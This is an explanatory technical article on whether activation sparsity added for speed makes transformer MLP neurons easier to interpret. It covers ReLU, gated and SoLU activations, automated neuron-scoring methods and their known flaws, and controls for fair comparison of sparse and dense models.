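# Does activation sparsity introduced for speed make language model neurons easier to interpret?

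## Neurons, activation sparsity and the ways of inducing it

A large language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. Nearly all current models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of up to several thousand numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and each layer in turn adds its output to those numbers. Attention layers carry information from one token to another. MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons, or feed-forward networks) work on each token separately. Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) report in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* that MLP layers account for over two-thirds of the parameters and, in larger models, over 80% of the arithmetic. The hidden units of an MLP layer are its neurons.

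Engineers want most neurons to output zero on any given token, because a computer can then skip them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain a network by breaking it into understandable components, want each neuron to represent something a person can name. People have long hoped that making a model sparse for speed would also make its neurons easier to interpret, since fewer would be active in each layer. Whether it does is an empirical question, and a muddled one, partly because "sparse" describes several quite different kinds of model.

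### What a neuron reads and writes

The original transformer used a plain MLP. Leaving out bias terms, it computes

MLP(x) = W · f(R x)

where x is the running state, R and W are weight matrices, and f is the activation function, which acts on each number separately. The neurons are easier to see one at a time. Row i of R is a vector rᵢ, column i of W is a vector wᵢ, and together they make up neuron i:

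aᵢ = f(rᵢ · x)

MLP(x) = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ

The neuron reads a single number from the state: how far x points along rᵢ. The function f turns that number into the activation aᵢ, and the neuron adds wᵢ, scaled by aᵢ, to the state. After training, rᵢ and wᵢ are fixed, while aᵢ changes from token to token. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) calls rᵢ the neuron's key and wᵢ its value. Understanding a neuron means knowing which inputs make aᵢ large and how adding wᵢ changes the model's prediction.

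Most current models use a gated MLP instead:

MLP(x) = W · (f(G x) ⊙ U x)

aᵢ = f(gᵢ · x) × (uᵢ · x)

The symbol ⊙ stands for entry-by-entry multiplication. Each neuron now computes two linear functions of its input. One passes through the activation function f and acts as a gate, which is multiplied by the other. With SiLU as f, this is SwiGLU, the design used in the Llama and Qwen models; Google's Gemma models use GELU instead. The third matrix adds parameters, so, as *Spark Transformer* (You, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out, designers usually give a gated layer two-thirds as many neurons as an ungated one with the same number of parameters.

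### Why some activation functions give exact zeros

Three functions matter here:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

SiLU(z) = z · σ(z), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

GELU(z) = z · Φ(z), with Φ the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution

ReLU outputs exactly zero for every negative input. SiLU and GELU multiply the input by a factor between 0 and 1. That factor shrinks as the input becomes more negative but never reaches zero, so a negative input gives a small negative output. At an input of −1, ReLU gives 0, GELU about −0.16 and SiLU about −0.27. Squared ReLU squares the output of ReLU, so it is zero for the same inputs.

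ReLU silences about half the neurons at the start of training, and the share then rises. *Bug or Feature²* (Shvetsov, Serkov et al., 2026) attributes the rise to a feedback loop. ReLU's outputs are never negative, and under the usual loss functions this makes early training push the weights downward on average. Lower weights make more inputs negative, which ReLU sets to zero. The paper's proof covers only simple networks near the start of training, but its experiments showed the same drift in several architectures, and also with GELU and SiLU, where it produces many tiny values but no exact zeros.

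Designers moved away from ReLU because other activation functions produced better models. ReLU's gradient is zero for negative inputs, so a neuron cannot learn from the tokens on which it is off. In *Stochastic activations*, Lomeli, Douze and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of a gated model with 3 billion parameters. The average benchmark score was 0.515 with SiLU and 0.486 with ReLU.

In a plain ReLU layer, a neuron's activation is either zero or positive. In a gated layer, it can also be negative, because the second reading, which multiplies the gate's output, can have either sign. For example, SiLU turns a gate reading of 2 into about 1.76, so the activation is 5.3 if the second reading is 3 and −5.3 if it is −3. SiLU turns a gate reading of −2 into about −0.24, so the same two values give −0.7 and 0.7. Positive and negative activations can therefore each arise in two ways.

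This makes neurons harder to explain. In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) examined a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B, an open model with SwiGLU layers, whose output vector points toward the token "again". When the gate and the second reading were both negative, the neuron was active where "again" was a likely next word, as its output vector suggests, for instance on "once". When the gate was positive and the second reading negative, it tended to precede adverbs such as "meanwhile" and "instead". They found no obvious pattern in the other two sign combinations. The activations that made sense were also much weaker than the neuron's strongest ones, so a list of its top examples would have missed them.

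### Activation sparsity and firing rate

Activation sparsity is the share of neurons in a layer that output zero on a given token, usually averaged over many tokens. Some papers also count values close to zero. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues, 2025) does so because the SiLU and GELU models it studies have no exact zeros. The strict definition is safer for interpretability, because a neuron with a small activation still contributes to the layer's output.

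A neuron's firing rate is the share of tokens on which its activation is non-zero. Averaged over a layer's neurons, it equals one minus the activation sparsity. For example, if each token activates 1,000 of a layer's 10,000 neurons, the activation sparsity is 90%. Over a million tokens, the layer produces a billion non-zero activations, an average of 100,000 per neuron, so the average neuron fires on 10% of tokens.

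Individual neurons can fire much more or less often than that average. If 500 neurons in the same layer fired on every token, that would leave only 500 activations per token for the other 9,500, which would each fire on about one token in nineteen on average. Some neurons almost never activate on any input, and researchers call these dead.

The number of active neurons also varies from token to token, unless the design fixes it. In a very sparse ReLU model, Cetin and colleagues found fewer than 30 active neurons per layer on average, but the tokens that activated the most neurons often activated more than ten times their layer's average. Fragments of web addresses such as "doi" activated few neurons, while "Vermont" and "formaldehyde" activated many.

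### How zeros save computation

When a neuron's activation is zero, the computer does not have to fetch its output vector from memory. In a gated layer, it can compute the gates first and skip the neuron's second dot product with the input wherever a gate is zero. For N neurons and a state of D numbers, Lomeli and colleagues calculate that this reduces the operations from 3ND to (3 − 2s)ND at sparsity s, or 1.2ND at 90% sparsity. Actual speedups are smaller than these counts suggest. On one CPU core, their model generated tokens 1.65 times as fast at 90% sparsity. Graphics processors are more efficient at dense arithmetic, and Cetin and colleagues needed purpose-built code to run a 2-billion-parameter model 20.5% faster.

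### Four routes to sparsity

The most direct way to induce activation sparsity is to train a model with ReLU or squared ReLU from the start. *BitSparse* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports 92.7% sparsity in Nemotron-H 8B, an NVIDIA model with squared ReLU, and 82% in a much smaller GPT, though neither model's training objective included a term that rewards zeros. Cetin and colleagues added such a term, a mild penalty on the size of activations, to a gated ReLU model and raised its sparsity from 84% (911 of 5,632 neurons active) to above 99% with little loss of quality.

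Relufication takes a model trained with a smooth activation function, such as SiLU or GELU, and replaces that function with ReLU. This damages the model, so engineers continue training it until it recovers. Lomeli and colleagues used ReLU for the last 5 to 10% of training and found that about 80% of activations were zero.

Top-k training fixes the sparsity level directly. During training, the layer keeps its k largest activations on each token and sets the rest to zero. You et al. trained a version of Gemma 2 from scratch with 8% of its MLP neurons active. Yin and Li (2026), in *SGA-Sparse*, converted trained Llama 3 models to 75–85% sparsity with about 30 billion tokens of further training.

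Magnitude thresholding requires no training. It removes activations below a cutoff from a finished model and leaves the weights unchanged. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Prox*, found that dropping the weakest 70% of activations raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by less than 3% in most of the models they tested. That figure assumes the true activations are known in advance, whereas their practical method has to estimate which neurons will matter. They present 60–70% sparsity as the range where this method does best against its rivals.

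The method of inducing sparsity matters for interpretability, even at the same level of sparsity. When a model trains with ReLU or top-k from the start, the zero activations can influence what each neuron learns to respond to. Relufication leaves less training time for this influence. Thresholding is applied after training, so it leaves every neuron's vectors unchanged.

### Polysemantic neurons, superposition and sparse autoencoders

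A monosemantic neuron responds to one concept, while a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated ones. Language models have many polysemantic neurons, and an observer can infer little from knowing that one is active. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

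One proposed cause is superposition, in which a layer represents more features (properties of the input that the model uses) than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. For example, suppose neuron A alone stands for French text, neuron B alone for legal language, and both together for computer code. The two neurons then represent three features. The model would confuse a French contract with code, but this matters little if French contracts are rare. Superposition therefore needs features that seldom occur together. It also makes neuron A harder to interpret, because the neuron responds to both French and code.

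Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to undo this from outside. An SAE is a separate network that someone trains on the activations of a finished model. It rewrites a layer's activation vector a as a sum of learned directions dⱼ:

a ≈ b + c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + cₘdₘ

c = ReLU(E(a − b) + e)

Here E is a weight matrix, b and e are bias vectors, and the coefficients c give the strength of each feature. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalizes large coefficients, so only a few are non-zero at a time. The number of directions m normally exceeds the number of neurons. Bricken and colleagues, for example, focused on a dictionary of 4,096 features for a layer of 512 neurons. The resulting features were easier to interpret than the neurons, which the method leaves unchanged.

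### Why sparsity might help

The case for sparsity inside the model follows from the same picture. In the example with French and code, the code feature exists only because A and B can be active together. If the layer allowed only one active neuron per token, code would need its own neuron or would not be represented. More generally, if eight neurons contribute to an output instead of a thousand, each has to supply a large part of it, rather than a small and rather meaningless one. The average neuron also fires on fewer tokens, so its role should be narrower. Korznikov and colleagues built their model on this expectation. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, of which at most eight are active on any token, and they argue that this forces each neuron to specialize.

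It is reasonable to guess that training a model to have sparse activations will make its neurons easier to interpret, but this needs testing. The efficiency literature sometimes treats the link as settled. Szatkowski and colleagues list interpretability among the benefits that earlier work has connected with activation sparsity, and cite Bricken and colleagues among others. In Bricken and colleagues' work, however, the sparsity that helped was in the autoencoder. They had also tried to make the language model itself sparse, but gave up because neurons could stay polysemantic even with only one active at a time.

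### Three different comparisons

Someone who plans to speed up a Llama model, and hopes to inspect it more easily afterwards, would want to know whether sparsifying a model makes its own neurons easier to interpret. The right test is to score the same model's neurons with and without the change. Thresholding makes this comparison especially clean because it leaves the weights unchanged, so any rise in scores comes from removing the weak activations.

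Comparing neuron interpretability between ReLU and gated models does not isolate the effect of sparsity. ReLU models are usually sparser, but a plain ReLU neuron also has one input weight vector instead of two, and its activation is never negative. At equal parameter count, the plain layer has 50% more neurons. Any of these differences could explain a higher interpretability score for the ReLU model, so that score would not show that adding zeros to a gated model helps.

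Sparse models tend to be wide, because keeping fewer neurons active reduces quality and adding neurons restores some of it. The extra width might itself make neurons easier to interpret, since fewer neurons need to represent several features when a layer has more of them. Korznikov and colleagues designed their experiment to separate the effect of sparsity from that of width. They trained 35 small models, combining seven widths with five settings for the number of active neurons, one of which imposed no limit. The width multiplier, which is the number of neurons in a layer divided by the size of the running state, ranged from 1 to 64. They could then compare a sparse model with an unrestricted one of the same width, and also with a narrower unrestricted one that predicts text equally well. A study with only the second comparison cannot separate the two effects.

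## How neuron interpretability is scored, and how sparsity can inflate the scores

Researchers have no direct measure of how interpretable a neuron is, so they compare models' neurons using four indirect ones. Simulation and detection test whether a written description of a neuron predicts when it is active. Probing tests whether the neuron tracks a property that people have labeled. Ablation tests how the model's output changes when the neuron is turned off. Several of these scores can rise when more of a model's activations are zero, even if its neurons respond to the same things as before.

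### Simulation

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used OpenAI's GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model, and then to score the descriptions. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, lay out the procedure:

1. Run GPT-2 XL on 50,000 text excerpts and record the neuron's activation on every token.
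2. Show GPT-4 the 20 excerpts with the strongest activations. It writes a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.
3. Give GPT-4 the explanation and some evaluation text, without the activations. It predicts the activation on each token.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and the true activations.

With aₜ as the true activation on token t, pₜ as the prediction, and ā and p̄ as their averages, the simulation score is

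score = Σ(aₜ − ā)(pₜ − p̄) / √[Σ(aₜ − ā)² × Σ(pₜ − p̄)²]

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the activations, and a score of 0 means the two have no linear relation.

The score depends heavily on the evaluation text. Random text gives a fair sample of the neuron's normal behavior, but most neurons activate rarely, so a small sample may contain hardly any activity to predict. Top-activating text has plenty of activity, but it leaves out weaker activations and the many passages on which the neuron does not activate. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported a score on a mixture of top-activating and random excerpts. The mixture gives higher scores than random text alone, but it still contains few activations of middling strength, where a polysemantic neuron's other meanings may appear.

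Even so, most explanations scored poorly. In its announcement of the work, OpenAI reported that just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had explanations scoring at least 0.8. It also said that training models with different activation functions improved the scores.

Simulation tends to penalize overly broad descriptions too lightly. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, gives the example of a feature that is active on the word "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". A simulator given only the description "the word stop" would predict activity on every "stop" and could still achieve a high correlation with the feature's actual activity.

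### Detection

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) treat a description as a classifier that should separate passages that activate a unit from passages that do not. They developed the method for SAE features, but it works for neurons too. A language model writes the description from 40 active passages of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked. A scorer, also a language model, then uses the description to label new, unmarked passages as active or silent.

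Their main tests use 100 active passages and 100 randomly chosen silent passages for each unit. To choose the active passages, they sort the candidates by activation strength, divide them into ten equal groups (deciles) and draw ten from each, so weak activations count as much as strong ones. The detection score is the share of passages that the scorer labels correctly, so guessing gives about 0.5.

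A variant called fuzzing marks some tokens in each passage, and the scorer judges whether the marked tokens fit the description. Fuzzing and simulation measure different things. One SAE feature, which responds to web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation. A scorer can easily tell a marked link from other marked text, but predicting which parts of the link activate the feature is much harder. Across 800 explanations, the rank correlation with simulation scores was 0.75 for fuzzing and 0.44 for detection. A model that does well on one measure may therefore not do well on another.

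### Probing

Probing starts from a known property instead of a description. The property might be that a text is in French, or that a chess position has a knight on a certain square. An analyst labels many inputs for the property, then treats each neuron as a classifier that predicts the property whenever its activation exceeds a cutoff. Precision is the share of those predictions that are right, and recall is the share of true cases that the neuron catches. F1 combines them:

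F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For example, suppose 100 inputs have the property and the neuron exceeds its cutoff on 120 inputs, including 80 of those 100. Precision is 0.67, recall is 0.80 and F1 is 0.73. The analyst repeats this for every neuron in the layer and reports the best F1.

Picking the best-scoring neuron favors wide layers, which have more chances to match the property by luck. Choosing the neuron on one set of inputs and measuring its F1 on another removes the effect of luck, but it doesn't help if both sets leave out other things the neuron responds to. A neuron that responds to both French and code would look like a perfect French detector on a dataset with no code.

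How much a neuron's score changes when weak activations are set to zero depends on the cutoff for counting an activation as a prediction. If the analyst picks the best cutoff for each neuron, weak activations already fall below it, so setting them to zero changes little. If any non-zero activation counts as a prediction, removing the weak ones can raise precision a lot.

Probes can also succeed on untrained networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that a simple probe predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance from the activations of a language model with random weights. That probe used the activations of a whole layer, not one neuron, but a high F1 for a single neuron should also be checked against a network with random weights.

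### Ablation

Ablation tests what a neuron does, rather than when it is active, as the other three methods do. The analyst sets the neuron's activation to zero, or to its average value, and compares the model's predictions before and after. If "promotes the word *again*" accurately describes a neuron, ablating the neuron should make *again* less likely where the neuron was active and change little else.

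Bills and colleagues also devised an ablation score for their explanations. They replaced the neuron's true activations with the simulated ones and measured how far the model's predictions moved:

ablation score = 1 − D(simulated) / D(average)

D(simulated) is the average distance between the model's original next-token predictions and its predictions when simulated activations replace the neuron's true ones. D(average) is the same distance when the neuron's average activation replaces them. The score is 1 if the simulated activations leave the output unchanged, and 0 if they preserve it no better than the average activation does. Calculating this score takes a lot of compute, so the team mostly used correlation, which they found to be a reasonable proxy.

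A unit can be easier to describe by its effects than by the inputs that activate it. Paulo and colleagues found an SAE feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation, but the texts that activate it have no simple description, and its detection score was only 0.6. Ablation can also mislead, because other parts of the network may compensate for the missing component, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* discusses. So a neuron's description may be correct even if turning the neuron off changes nothing.

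### How zeros raise a score

A hypothetical neuron's strongest activations are all on travel words, but it also fires weakly on many other things. Its description is "words about travel". A detection test draws ten passages on which the neuron fires, three of them about travel, and ten on which it is silent. The scorer accepts the three travel passages, wrongly rejects the other seven active ones and correctly rejects all ten silent ones. It is right 13 times out of 20, a score of 0.65.

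Setting the weak activations to zero doesn't change the neuron's weights, but the passages that activated it weakly now count as inactive. All ten active passages in a new test are therefore about travel, and the scorer gets 20 out of 20.

A simulation score would barely reflect the difference. Suppose a neuron reads a text of 100 tokens, and its activation is 10 on three travel words, 3 on seven other words, and 0 on the remaining 90. A simulator that predicts activity only on the travel words has a correlation of 0.91 with the neuron, because strong activations dominate the calculation. Removing the weak activations raises the correlation to 1. The same change can therefore appear as a large improvement on one measure and a small one on another.

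The perfect score is misleading if the analyst ignores the weak activations only while scoring, because they still affect the model's output and the description misses them. If the model itself runs with those activations set to zero, the description covers everything the neuron contributes, but the neuron still has not learned a cleaner concept. Paulo and colleagues saw a small rise of this kind in Gemma 2 9B, where the median detection score of neurons went from 0.57 to 0.59 when they kept only the 32 most active neurons on each token instead of 256.

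A poor description can also score well when its neuron rarely fires. Suppose a neuron is active in 100 of 100,000 passages. Its description fits all 100, but it also fits 1% of the silent passages, or 999 of them. A detection test with equal numbers of active and silent passages would give the description a score of about 0.995, but only 9% of the passages it fits activate the neuron. If the neuron were active in 10,000 passages, the same error rates would give the same score, but 92% of the passages the description fits would activate the neuron.

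Dense neurons have the opposite problem of too few silent passages. If a neuron fires on 10% of tokens, independently on each token, only about 3% of 32-token passages contain no activity. A SwiGLU neuron has almost no silent passages, so the analyst has to choose a cutoff below which the neuron counts as silent, and that choice determines the firing rate.

### Flaws that researchers have found in neuron scores

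Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested GPT-4's explanations of the 0.6% of GPT-2 XL neurons that GPT-4's own scores rated as well explained. They treated each explanation as a prediction of when the neuron would be active. Precision was 0.64, so more than a third of the predicted activations did not occur. The explanations were considerably too broad despite their high simulation scores.

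Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found a shortcut in the same evaluation data. OpenAI's files list each neuron's five top-activating excerpts first, followed by the random ones. A rule that predicts activity on every token of the first five excerpts and nowhere else averaged a correlation of 0.227 over 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4 using the explanations. Predicting, for every token, the true average activation of its excerpt gave 0.288.

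GPT-4 did not see the order of the excerpts, so it cannot have used this rule. The result still matters because a simulator can score well on a mixture of top-activating and random text by recognizing the top-activating excerpts, without knowing which words in them activate the neuron. A newer scoring model, Jev, scored 0.197 with the correct explanations and 0.017 when Chen shuffled them among the neurons, so the explanations did contain some information.

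Scores also depend on how much of a neuron's behavior a description has to cover. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) split each neuron's strongly activating text into groups, on average between two and six per neuron, and wrote a separate explanation for each group. This is a sensible way to describe a polysemantic neuron, but a high score for one of these explanations means only that it fits one group of strong activations. It can't be compared with the score of a single description tested on everything the neuron does.

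### Flaws shown only for SAE features

Most recent criticism of automated scoring concerns SAE features. Neurons are scored with the same methods, so their scores may well have the same problems, though the size of the effect could differ.

Chen found another shortcut in fuzzing tests for 500 SAE features of GPT-2 small. The software had cropped most active passages so that the strongest activation fell on the middle token. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked was right 97.9% of the time, averaged over active and inactive passages, compared with 83.8% for the language models that had read the explanations. Chen reconstructed the marks from the software's code because the files did not include them. The rule does not work in detection tests, where the passages have no marks. Chen also found no clear evidence that such cues change which features rank highest, so the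 shortcut casts more doubt on how high the scores are than on how they rank the features.

Even features of an untrained network can score well. For *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. In many settings the two kinds of SAE got similar fuzzing and detection scores, especially in the larger models. Scores fell to around chance only when the researchers gave each token a new random input vector every time it appeared.

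The likely reason is that a random network still passes on information about which token it is processing. An SAE can therefore find features that respond to a single word, which a description such as "the word *table*" captures accurately. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread across tokens. Features from random networks tended to concentrate on one or a few tokens, while those from trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. A feature can score highly because it is easy to describe, even if it is of little interest.

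Scores for the same feature also vary from one run to the next, as van der Ben, Roch and colleagues found in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026). They repeated the scoring with different text collections, different random draws of passages, different explainer models and reworded explanations. They measured repeatability as

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

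where ICC stands for intraclass correlation coefficient. It is 1 if each feature always gets the same score, and near 0 if differences between features are mostly noise. When only the draw of passages changed, detection had an ICC of 0.18 on Pythia-160M and 0.07 on Apertus-8B, an open Swiss model. For simulation it was slightly below zero on both. Changing the explainer did much less harm to detection, with ICCs of 0.75 and 0.85.

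Averages were steadier than individual scores. On Pythia-160M, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four text collections, although the mean simulation score ranged from 0.567 to 0.705. If neurons behave similarly, comparing average detection scores over hundreds of neurons on the same text can be informative, even though any one neuron's score is not. Comparing scores from different papers is much riskier.

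Scores also depend on which language model does the scoring. For the same explanations, Paulo and colleagues got a median simulation score of 0.33 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.26 with Llama 3.1 8B.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, collected explanations from three language models for each of 16,384 SAE features and scored them in three ways. They note that different models' explanations of a feature often contradict each other, and that scoring methods can give conflicting results for the same explanation. They also compared automatic labels with a careful review of 233 features by one of the researchers, with help from a language model. The review judged some features to be noisy, meaning that the passages where they were active had no coherent pattern. A procedure based on scores alone labeled 58% of these noisy features as well explained. Human judgment is also an imperfect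 standard, since three experts who used the system differed, mainly over whether a feature was well explained or noisy.

### Controls for comparing sparse and dense models

The most important control is to match firing rates. Suppose each neuron in a sparse model fires on 1% of tokens and the neurons' detection scores average 0.80, compared with 0.60 for a dense model. For each dense neuron, the analyst finds the cutoff that only 1% of its activations exceed, sets everything below it to zero and repeats the test. If the dense model's average rises to 0.79, almost all of the gap came from removing weak activations, which doesn't require training a sparse model. If the average stays at 0.60, the sparse model's neurons probably do respond to more coherent patterns.

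Matching the two models' average activation rates is not enough, because rates vary widely between neurons. The analyst should compare neurons with similar rates and, in gated models, apply the cutoff to absolute values, since activations can be negative. The dense model's score without a cutoff is also worth reporting.

Tests should also cover the whole range of activations. Paulo and colleagues describe an SAE feature whose top examples led to an explanation about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect, which scored 0.74 on detection. Examples from the whole range led to an explanation that also covered "buffs" and the television character Buffy, which scored 0.93. Broad sampling does not always help. For another feature, the top examples showed a clear pattern about food and led to an explanation that scored 0.89, while the wider sample led to a vague one that scored 0.54. Deciles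 also divide only the non-zero activations, so the weakest decile in a sparse model may contain much stronger activations than the weakest decile in a dense one. Matching firing rates reduces this difference.

Random silent passages are too easy to reject, especially for neurons that rarely fire. Hard negative examples are silent passages that resemble the active ones. For the "stop" feature, they would include "bus stop" and "stop the car". For the travel neuron, they might be passages about commuting that leave it silent. EleutherAI also suggests using passages that activate a similar feature. For neurons, passages that activate a neuron with a similar output vector could work the same way.

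Random baselines show how much of a score comes from the individual neurons rather than from the data and the layer. The analyst can give every neuron in a layer a random weight, add up the weighted activations, apply a cutoff that matches the real neurons' firing rate, and score the result as if it were a neuron. If real neurons score no higher than these random directions, individual neurons are no better a unit for interpreting the layer than random combinations of neurons. Scoring the neurons of an untrained copy of the model, as Heap and colleagues recommend for SAEs, shows how much of the score depends on training.

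Dead neurons need to be counted because they have no active passages and so receive no score. If sparse training leaves 4,000 of a layer's 10,000 neurons dead, the average score covers only the other 6,000. That average could rise simply because the dead neurons would have been the hardest to explain. Excluding neurons that fire too rarely for a proper test has a similar effect and can remove a large share of the units. When van der Ben and colleagues required exactly ten activating examples, they lost 51% of their SAE features in Apertus-8B.

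## Softmax linear units and OpenAI's sparse activation function

In 2022 and 2023, teams at Anthropic and OpenAI changed the activation function of language models to make the neurons easier to interpret, not to save computation. Most current models use gated layers instead, but Anthropic's work still gives the clearest account of how a layer's neurons can look easy to interpret while other features stay hidden.

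### How SoLU works

Anthropic's researchers had reverse-engineered small transformers made only of attention layers, but they had made little progress with MLP layers, where many neurons seemed polysemantic. They suspected that superposition was the cause, and guessed that it would be easier to train a model with less of it than to untangle it afterwards. So in *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues looked for an activation function that would make superposition more difficult.

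They wanted strongly active neurons to suppress the others in their layer. GELU cannot do this, because it acts on each neuron's reading separately. However, GELU is close to z · σ(1.7z), and the sigmoid σ has a natural extension to many numbers at once, called softmax. Putting softmax in its place gives the softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

SoLU(z) = z ⊙ softmax(z)

softmax(z)ᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ))

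Here z is the list of readings that the layer's neurons take from the running state. The outputs of softmax are positive and add up to 1, and the exponential gives most of that total to the largest readings. With four neurons, for example:

SoLU(4, 0, 0, 0) ≈ (3.8, 0, 0, 0)

SoLU(4, 1, 4, 1) ≈ (1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02)

SoLU(2, 2, 2, 2) = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)

In the second case, the two large values reduce the two small ones to almost zero. The first and third input vectors have the same length, but SoLU keeps about 95% of that length when it all lies on one neuron and only 25% when it is spread evenly over four. A feature spread across many neurons therefore produces a weak output, which should push training toward giving features their own neurons.

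### The loss in quality and the added LayerNorm

On its own, SoLU made models perform like ordinary models 30–50% smaller, and the loss was greater in larger models. The superposition hypothesis predicts such a loss, because a layer can represent fewer features if they cannot share neurons.

Elhage and colleagues then found that adding a LayerNorm directly after SoLU removed the performance loss. LayerNorm, a standard transformer component, subtracts the average of a list of numbers from each number and divides the results by the list's standard deviation. They added it on a hunch that the activations were badly scaled and that fixing this would help training.

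They tested the combination in models from 10 million to 50 billion parameters. Each SoLU model predicted text about as well as an ordinary model between 0.95 and 1.05 times its size. Benchmark results were also similar overall, though SoLU models seemed to do better at arithmetic and worse on TriviaQA. The team had not tuned any training settings for SoLU, so the comparison probably doesn't overstate its performance.

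### The blinded ratings

Some of the researchers rated the neurons by hand to find out whether they had become easier to interpret. For each neuron, a rater saw about 20 text snippets, each a few paragraphs long, on which the neuron was strongly active. Shades of red marked how active it was on each token. The rater had one or two minutes to look for a single rule or category, such as the word "apple" or any phrase about music. If the rule covered at least 80% of the neuron's strongest activations, the rater marked the neuron as interpretable.

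The raters did this for models with 1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers, judging 60 neurons from the SoLU model and 60 from the ordinary model at each size. They saw the neurons in random order and did not know which model each came from.

In the four models with 1 to 40 layers, raters marked about 35% of the ordinary neurons and 60% of the SoLU neurons as interpretable. The gap was similar at each size, and across 480 neurons it is much too large to be due to chance. In the 64-layer model, which had 50 billion parameters, the figures were 33% and 42%. That is about 20 neurons against 25, a difference that chance could easily produce.

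Elhage and colleagues did not know why the effect shrank. One suggestion was that neurons in a larger model represent more sophisticated concepts, which a rater cannot recognize in two minutes. Atkinson and Feucht note that OpenAI's automated explanation scores for ordinary models also dropped steeply as the explained model grew. But SoLU may also work less well in deep models, and the ratings cannot separate the two possibilities.

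Two of the raters accepted about 40% of ordinary neurons and the third only about 20%, but all three accepted about 60% of SoLU neurons. When they discussed their ratings afterwards, the third rater seemed less willing to ignore small activations. This could mean that SoLU's advantage grows under a stricter definition of interpretability, though Elhage and colleagues were reluctant to conclude much from one person's ratings.

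The test had two other weaknesses. Raters saw only snippets that activated the neuron, so they could easily miss that it responded to only some cases of the pattern they had in mind. They also saw only its strongest activations, so a neuron like the travel neuron in the previous section, which fires strongly on travel words and weakly on many other things, would pass the test.

### What the neurons responded to

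The team also explored SoLU models without systematically comparing them with ordinary ones. The one-layer model was the easiest to check, because its neurons can only raise or lower the probabilities of particular next tokens. One neuron appeared to fire on base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of mixed letters and digits. Its output weights raised the probability of random-looking mixed-case strings and lowered that of common English words, so its effect on the output matched the text that activated it.

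In larger models, the neurons' roles changed with depth. Many early neurons combined tokens into words, such as one that fired on "ing" when it completed "Trending". Others recognized a token in only one language. One neuron fired on "die" in German, another in Dutch and a third in Afrikaans, and none fired on the English verb. Neurons in the middle layers were more abstract, including one that responded to numbers only when they counted people. Late neurons often split words into tokens again. One fired on "st" and made "rag" more likely, which helps the model write "stragglers".

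SoLU seems to have made the most difference in the first MLP layer. Despite considerable effort, the researchers had understood almost nothing in that layer of ordinary models, but they could quickly make sense of many of its neurons in SoLU models. This evidence is weaker than the blinded ratings because the researchers chose the examples themselves, but it suggests that the ratings reflect a difference that is useful in practice.

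### How LayerNorm let hidden features back in

The LayerNorm that restored quality also undid part of what SoLU was supposed to do. Leaving out its learned scale and shift, LayerNorm computes

LN(a) = (a − mean(a)) / sd(a)

where sd is the standard deviation. If every entry of a is divided by the same positive number, the mean and the standard deviation shrink by the same factor, and the result is unchanged. The denominator of softmax is such a number, because all the neurons share it on a given token. It therefore cancels:

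LN(SoLU(z)) = LN(z ⊙ exp(z))

The exponential still favors large values over small ones on the same token. But the denominator, which makes activity spread across many neurons weak compared with activity on a single neuron, has no effect on the rest of the model. It changes only the activations before the LayerNorm, which are the ones the raters judged.

The earlier example of superposition shows what can go wrong. There, neuron A alone stood for French text, and neurons A and B together stood for computer code. Suppose they belong to a layer of four neurons:

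| | French text | Computer code |
|---|---|---|
| Readings | (4, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0, 0) |
| After SoLU | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0) |
| After LayerNorm | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |

After SoLU, neuron A is ten times as active on French as on code. Its top examples would all be French, so a rater would call it a French neuron. After LayerNorm, it is less than twice as active on French as on code, so the rest of the model receives a strong signal for code as well. The code feature is still spread over two neurons, but it is now much easier to overlook.

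Elhage and colleagues suspected this was happening in their models. They proposed that a SoLU layer holds two tiers of features. Some have their own neurons and dominate the layer whenever they are present. The others are spread over many neurons and matter mainly when none of the first kind is active, because LayerNorm then scales them up.

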